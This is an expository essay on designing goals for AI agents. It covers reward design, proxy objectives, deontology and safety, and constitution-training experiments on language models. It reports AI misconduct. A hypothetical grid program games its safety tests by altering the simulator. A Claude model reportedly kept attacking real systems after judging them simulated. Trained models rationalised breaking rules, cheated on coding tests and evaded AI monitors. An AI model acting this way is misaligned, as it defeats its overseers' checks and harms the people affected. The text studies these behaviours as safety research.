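A person who adopts a rule has to follow it with the same biased mind that chose it, but the designer of an artificial agent can give the agent a goal that differs from her own. Society would do something similar if it appointed Rogoff's central banker, who dislikes inflation more than society does. So would a carmaker that wanted to save as many lives as possible but sold cars that put their passengers first. In machine learning, the choice of goal can be stated exactly, and researchers have measured how much difference it makes.

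### The optimal reward problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect *reward*, a number it receives after each step. Designers usually reward an agent for exactly what they want it to achieve. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that designers should often use a different reward if the agent has limited memory, knowledge or computing power.

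Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) state the problem compactly in *Strong Mitigation*. Let *h* be a history, the full record of what an agent observes and does, and let U(*h*) be the score that the designer's own objective gives it. The designer has a set of reward functions to choose from, and the optimal one is

R* = the R that maximises E[U(*h*)], where *h* is a history produced by the agent when R guides it.

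The designer judges R only by how well the behaviour it leads to meets the designer's objective. This is indirect application in mathematical form, since the designer ranks goals for the agent by what would happen if the agent had them.

In one of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms on a grid of nine squares, divided into three corridors. There is always one worm at the dead end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. But the bird can see a worm only when it is on the same square, and it plans as if its current observation contained all the relevant information, so it does not keep track of which corridors it has already checked.

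The researchers gave the bird a reward with two parts, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty part was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it last took one step ago earns 0, and one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9. They searched for the weights on the two parts that led the bird to eat the most worms, and found 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty.

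| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Limited bird, rewarded only for eating | 0.09 |
| Limited bird, best reward found | 745 |
| Bird that keeps track of where it has looked | 1,153 |

The bird with the designer's own goal did far worse than one that moved at random, probably because it kept returning to where it had once found food. No worm can appear there until the bird has eaten somewhere else. The reward for novelty sent the bird round the other corridors, which made up for much of its missing memory.

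In a second environment, the agent had a different limitation and needed a different reward. The shortest route to the food passed through a dark room where the agent could not tell two squares apart. When the researchers rewarded it only for eating, it wandered in and out of the room and ate 138 worms per 10,000 steps. When they also penalised it for entering places where its predictions kept failing, it took the longer route and ate 895, close to the 903 eaten by the best agent that avoided the room.

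### Why an unlimited agent gains nothing

An unlimited agent can find the best of all possible policies for any reward it is given. If its reward is the designer's objective, it finds the policy that the designer would rank highest, so no other reward could lead it to a better one. Sorg and colleagues offered this as a conjecture, and Bratman and colleagues list it among the known results. The claim parallels the earlier proof that direct and indirect application agree for an agent that makes no errors and can adopt any procedure.

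Sorg and colleagues illustrated the point by changing how many steps ahead the bird could plan, in a version where it could see the worm. With no planning, the bird moved at random, so its reward made no difference. With eight steps, the most it ever needed, it did as well as possible on the designer's own objective. Between these extremes, a better reward helped, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

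The argument assumes that the environment responds only to what the agent does. It doesn't apply to Rogoff's banker, because the public sets wages according to what it expects the banker to do. So a designer could have a reason to give even an unlimited agent a different goal, if other people could find out what the goal was.

The 2010 experiments showed that better rewards existed, but did not count the computing time needed to find them. Bratman and colleagues did count it. When an agent's computing time is fixed, searching for a better reward is worthwhile only if it improves performance more than spending the same time on planning would. For example, suppose an agent has 100 milliseconds for each decision. The search is worthwhile if the agent earns 8 points by spending all of that time on planning, but 10 by spending 60 milliseconds on planning and 40 on improving its reward. Bratman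 and colleagues built agents that divide their computing time in this way. These did better than agents that spent all of it on pursuing the designer's objective, both in several simple environments designed to illustrate the effect and in the board game Othello.

All this work assumes that the designer can write down what she wants, as she can when her objective is a count of worms. If she can't state her objective accurately, a more capable agent may be worse for her.

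### Objectives that leave something out

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study that situation in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores only outcomes and *deontological* if it scores the agent's actions directly. These labels do not match the moral theories exactly. For example, training a system to imitate human actions counts as deontological here, even if the people it imitates have no sense of duty.

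In their model, the designer's true preferences assign every outcome a value between −1 and 1. She cannot state them in full, so the agent receives an approximation, the *proxy*. The agent knows how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An agent whose *policy* was chosen in ignorance is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained control system falls over and lies there. An agent that very skillfully pursues a *goal* chosen in ignorance might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between the performance of these two agents.

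Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences a safe proxy must contain. Let *T* be the safety threshold, and let *b* be the average result of skilfully pursuing the best goal chosen in ignorance, plus half its standard deviation. Let *p* be the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome has the highest such chance. The information required, in bits, is at least

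(1/*p*) × [*T* log₂(*T*/*b*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *b*))].

The bracket measures roughly how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The formula includes the factor 1/*p* because the safe outcome may be unreachable, so the designer has to supply alternatives. If *T* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. A safe proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, if *p* is one in a million, and at least half a gigabyte if *p* is one in a billion.

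Marklund and colleagues think the true figure is far beyond reach. They consider a program that maintains an electricity grid's software. An outcome is then a whole record of future requests, data and test results. Writing one down might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. By their own account, however, the bracket in the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long an outcome takes to describe. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to identify a safe one.

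The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns that one blackout is terrible learns nothing about another. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would hardly help, but they assume that reaching any outcome in a group is no easier than reaching a particular one. Yet "the power stays on and nobody has tampered with the tests" is usually much easier to achieve than any one detailed future that fits the description. The theorems show how an imperfect objective could lead to catastrophe, but they give little reason to think that real objectives need an impossible amount of detail.

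The danger they describe does not depend on these figures. Suppose the designer of the grid software rewards it for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable program could reduce outages by loosening the limits that trigger the shutdowns, then pass the tests by altering the simulator. The designer can forbid only the tricks she has thought of.

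Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities can make even a poor proxy useful. For example, an agent might have 1,000 possible plans. The proxy is accurate for 999 of them, whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other plan has a value of −100, but a flaw in the proxy gives it the highest score. The agent examines some plans at random and carries out the one that scores highest.

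| Plans examined | Average result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 100 | −1.1 |
| 1,000 | −100 |

A little searching helps because the proxy is usually right, but an exhaustive search always finds its flaw. For Sorg and colleagues, greater capability reduces the benefit of giving the agent a goal different from the designer's, while here it increases the harm of doing so by mistake. The two results are consistent because the designer in Sorg and colleagues' case chose the agent's goal by testing which one best served her own.

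The theorems cover objectives fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent could keep learning what the designer wants, which may reduce how much she must specify at the start. They also leave open whether the results apply to systems that stop learning before release, since such systems may not be pursuing any objective.

An agent that keeps learning a person's values can also affect those values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people whose assistants pull them towards an older picture of their own values. Take a simple version with one person, whose circumstances call for values that change by 1 unit a year. Each year she closes a tenth of the gap between her values and those that would suit her circumstances, so without an assistant she ends up 10 units behind. Suppose an assistant also pulls her a fifth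 of the way towards its picture of her values each year. If it closes a fifth of the gap between that picture and her actual values each year, she ends up 20 units behind. If it closes only a fiftieth, she ends up 110 units behind. The model assumes that circumstances determine which values suit people best, which is questionable for moral values. But it shows that an assistant could match its user closely and still hold her back.

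### Moral principles and safety

A designer who cannot list everything she cares about could perhaps give the agent a moral theory instead. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that this would not necessarily make the agent safe. He calls an AI *morally aligned* only if it has plausible moral rules that can evaluate almost anything it might do, and those rules largely guide its behaviour. He calls it *safe* if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot is safe but immoral if only a few researchers can talk to it and they ignore its insults. A consequentialist AI could follow its theory perfectly and still be unsafe, for example by sacrificing many human test subjects.

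When morality and safety conflict and the possible harm is extreme, D'Alessandro would put safety first. One reason is that human extinction is permanent, while people can usually undo a safety measure. Other reasons are that morality may not be the only thing that matters and that there may be no moral truths for a machine to follow. He also cites Bernard Williams's suggestion that people could rightly resist wise and benevolent aliens who had concluded that the universe would be better without humans.

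The first reason should persuade even someone who is sure that morality always comes first. She can trust an AI's moral verdict only if the designers chose the right theory, the training instilled it, the AI applies it correctly in straightforward cases, and the AI also applies it correctly when it has to approximate. If these four conditions are independent and each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that all four hold is about 66 per cent. A consequentialist could therefore have good consequentialist reasons not to build an AI that acts on consequentialism.

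Deontology may not be the safer choice, even though it restricts harmful acts. D'Alessandro considers moderate versions, on which the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing benefits. If harms count ten times as much, it seems wrong to create a life with 900 units of pleasure and 100 of pain, because the pain counts as 1,000. On this view, almost nobody should have children. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill make a related argument. Everyday acts change who will be born, and so cause countless future harms as well as benefits. If harms count for more, a person should apparently do as little as possible.

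An AI that accepted such arguments might refuse to help or switch itself off, but D'Alessandro points out that developers would probably replace a system that refused, and might have built it so that it could not switch itself off. If the AI expected people to use it to create 10²³ new minds, and aimed to commit as few wrong acts as possible over its whole existence, killing the roughly ten billion people alive would seem the lesser wrong. It would also matter whether the AI counted the acts of later versions as its own, much as it matters whether a machine's killing is its builder's act.

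This scenario arises only if the AI holds a demanding view about creating people, has an aim that covers all of its future conduct, and is willing to accept whatever the argument implies. D'Alessandro does not claim that deontologists accept the conclusion. He thinks that most people would count it as evidence against their favourite theory if they found that it permitted extinction, but that we cannot rely on an AI to do the same.

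The aim of committing as few wrong acts as possible is also a consequentialist objective in Marklund and colleagues' sense if the outcome includes the record of the AI's future acts. Unlike a ban on killing now, this aim gives the AI a future to bring about, and therefore a reason to remove obstacles to it. A designer who wants the caution that people associate with deontology should therefore avoid turning prohibitions into goals of minimizing future violations.

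### Fixed rules and judgment in language models

Companies that train large language models write documents that describe how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, and use them in training. They do not usually give a model a single moral theory. A company writing such a document has to decide what to settle with a fixed rule and what to leave to the model's judgment. Some of the reasons for choosing one or the other concern the particular request, and others concern the policy.

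Suppose 10,000 people ask a model how to make a poison, and 10 of them want to hurt someone. If the model answers, each of those 10 has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and each success does 20,000 units of harm. Each of the other 9,990 people gains 1 unit of benefit from an answer. Answering everyone therefore has an expected benefit of 9,990 units and an expected harm of 20,000. The model cannot tell who is dangerous, so each answer does about 1 unit more harm than good on average. Refusing is therefore right when each request is judged on its own, and a model that reasoned well about each request would not need a rule.

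Now suppose that 200 of the harmless users, and nobody else, attach a letter from a university. Answering those 200 seems clearly better than refusing them. But if people learn that a letter works, 5 of the 10 dangerous users may forge one, and the expected harm from answering those 5 is 10,000. This is a reason to have a fixed rule even while every letter is still genuine. Once forgeries are common, a letter is poor evidence and judging case by case would also favor refusing, but by then the model may already have helped a poisoner.

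Another policy-level reason for fixed rules is that copies of a model share their mistakes. If each of 1,000 doctors has a separate 1 per cent chance of misjudging a type of case, about ten of them will get it wrong. If 1,000 copies of a model share one judgment with a 1 per cent chance of being mistaken, the average number of errors is the same, but usually none of the copies will get it wrong and occasionally all of them will. A fixed rule is more valuable for the copies if many simultaneous errors would be much worse than the same number spread over time, for example because they would overwhelm hospitals. But if the rule is mistaken, every copy will follow it.

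The main argument for judgment is that rule writers cannot foresee every request. A rule against discussing poisons would stop a model from telling a parent what to do when a child has swallowed bleach. The writers can add an exception, but there will always be other cases they have missed. The model's behaviour in those cases depends on how it generalises from its training.

### Training on four ethical theories

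Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They wrote four ten-article constitutions. One is consequentialist, one deontological and one based on virtue ethics, and the fourth requires the model to serve human authority and leave all ultimate goals to people. The consequentialist constitution distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure, and allows agents to use rules of thumb, social norms and moral intuitions when these reliably lead to better outcomes.

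The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a small language model, and trained it to be helpful without teaching it to refuse anything. A larger model then criticised and rewrote its harmful answers using one of the constitutions, and the researchers trained the small model on the revised answers. When someone asked for ways to ruin a colleague's reputation, all four constitutions led to a refusal, but for different reasons. The consequentialist answer mentioned the damage to trust and teamwork, and the deontological one the colleague's inviolable dignity.

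The researchers trained each model on 500 ordinary examples and 500 about safety. For four "broad" models, one per constitution, the safety examples covered many kinds of harmful request. For eight "narrow" models, they covered only harassment or only illegal activity. The researchers removed any narrow examples that overlapped with certain other categories, so that they could test the models on harms absent from this training.

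Before the safety training, more than 90 per cent of the model's answers to a standard set of harmful requests were unsafe. Even the least successful narrow model reduced this share by about 56 percentage points, though roughly a third of its answers were still unsafe. Among the broad models, the one trained on virtue ethics was the safest and the subordinate one the least safe, with no significant difference between the other two. But among the models trained only on harassment, the consequentialist one was the safest. On misinformation, the consequentialist model did as well as the deontological and virtue-based ones when the training was broad, but worse when it was narrow. The best constitution may therefore depend on whether a model has been trained on every kind of case or has to generalise.

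The models' answers also partly reflected the outlook of their constitutions. The researchers asked the models whether they endorsed 360 statements about happiness, duty, virtue and deference to authority. Consequentialist training made the models agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and deontological training had the opposite effect. The subordinate models matched their constitution least clearly, partly because the broad one hedged so much.

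Del Pinal and colleagues used one small model, simple versions of each theory and only two narrow kinds of training. They also note that all reasonable theories tend to recommend the same responses to the harmful requests in their tests. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which theory would make a model safest where the theories disagree. A model whose answers favor outcomes over rules might not break a rule when doing so would help, just as people's verdicts on trolley cases poorly predicted how they treated a stranger's money.

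### Rules with and without reasons

A rule may generalise badly if the model does not learn the reason for it. A model trained to refuse questions about picking locks might learn to protect people's homes, or it might learn to refuse anything that mentions locks, including a question from someone locked out of her own house. But a model that does learn the reason may make exceptions where the reason seems not to apply. If it avoids a harmful act only because the act would damage public trust, it may conclude that the act is fine when nobody will find out.

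Earlier work gave some support to teaching models the reasons for their rules. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a study by Chloe Li and others in which models were less likely to reinterpret their rules to excuse breaking them if training had explained the values behind those rules. It also cites Anthropic research that found explaining reasons can improve how models generalise. But models do sometimes find arguments for ignoring limits. In one recent incident, a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems after reasoning that they were simulated.

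Khursheed and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. The rules were to avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The last two were easy to measure because the original model lacked these preferences. One constitution gave no reasons for the rules. In another, the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third justified the other four rules by the rule to favour America, for example on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

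The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, but still penalised answers to the same requests in ordinary language. The original model at first gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of the rewritten test requests. After 60 steps of this training, it did so for 82 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for models trained on the constitutions. After 120 steps, those models were about as harmful as the original had become. When the researchers also rewarded the models for following the constitution on some other requests, the figure after 120 steps was still 65 per cent.

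The rule against harm does not seem to have caused even the delay, because a model whose constitution omitted the rule learned to give harmful answers about as slowly. Reminding the trained models of their constitution did not bring their harmful answers back near the earlier level.

The constitution did change how the models reasoned. When they gave harmful answers, they first argued 92 per cent of the time that their rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv, a makeshift knife, was "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same training, did this for only 34 per cent of its harmful answers, but it gave harmful answers at a similar rate. This suggests that much of the arguing was rationalisation rather than the cause of the behaviour.

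In the second experiment, the researchers trained models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested them on tasks they could pass only by cheating. On one set of tests, the original model's cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The models trained on constitutions also learned to cheat, even when the researchers mixed in training that rewarded following the constitution. But on written tasks quite unlike programming, they cheated only about half as often as the original model. On one set of programming tests, AI monitors caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' cheats, apparently because those models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to detect.

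The reasons for the rules made little difference in either experiment. In the first, models given no reasons argued that the harm rule did not apply about as often as models given reasons, and in similar ways. Models could dispute what counts as "serious harm" without disputing why it matters. The second experiment did not include the constitution without reasons. The results do not support the worry that giving a reason makes a rule easier to argue away, but they also suggest that a reason may not keep models from breaking a rule when training rewards breaking it.

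Khursheed and colleagues studied one modestly sized model and trained it only once on each constitution. They also rewarded misconduct much more directly than a developer normally would. Li's study measured how models behaved without such rewards, so both findings may be right. The third constitution directed the model to avoid harm for America's sake rather than out of concern for the people who would suffer. Further training often weakened the model's preference for America, even when the researchers were still rewarding it for following the constitution.
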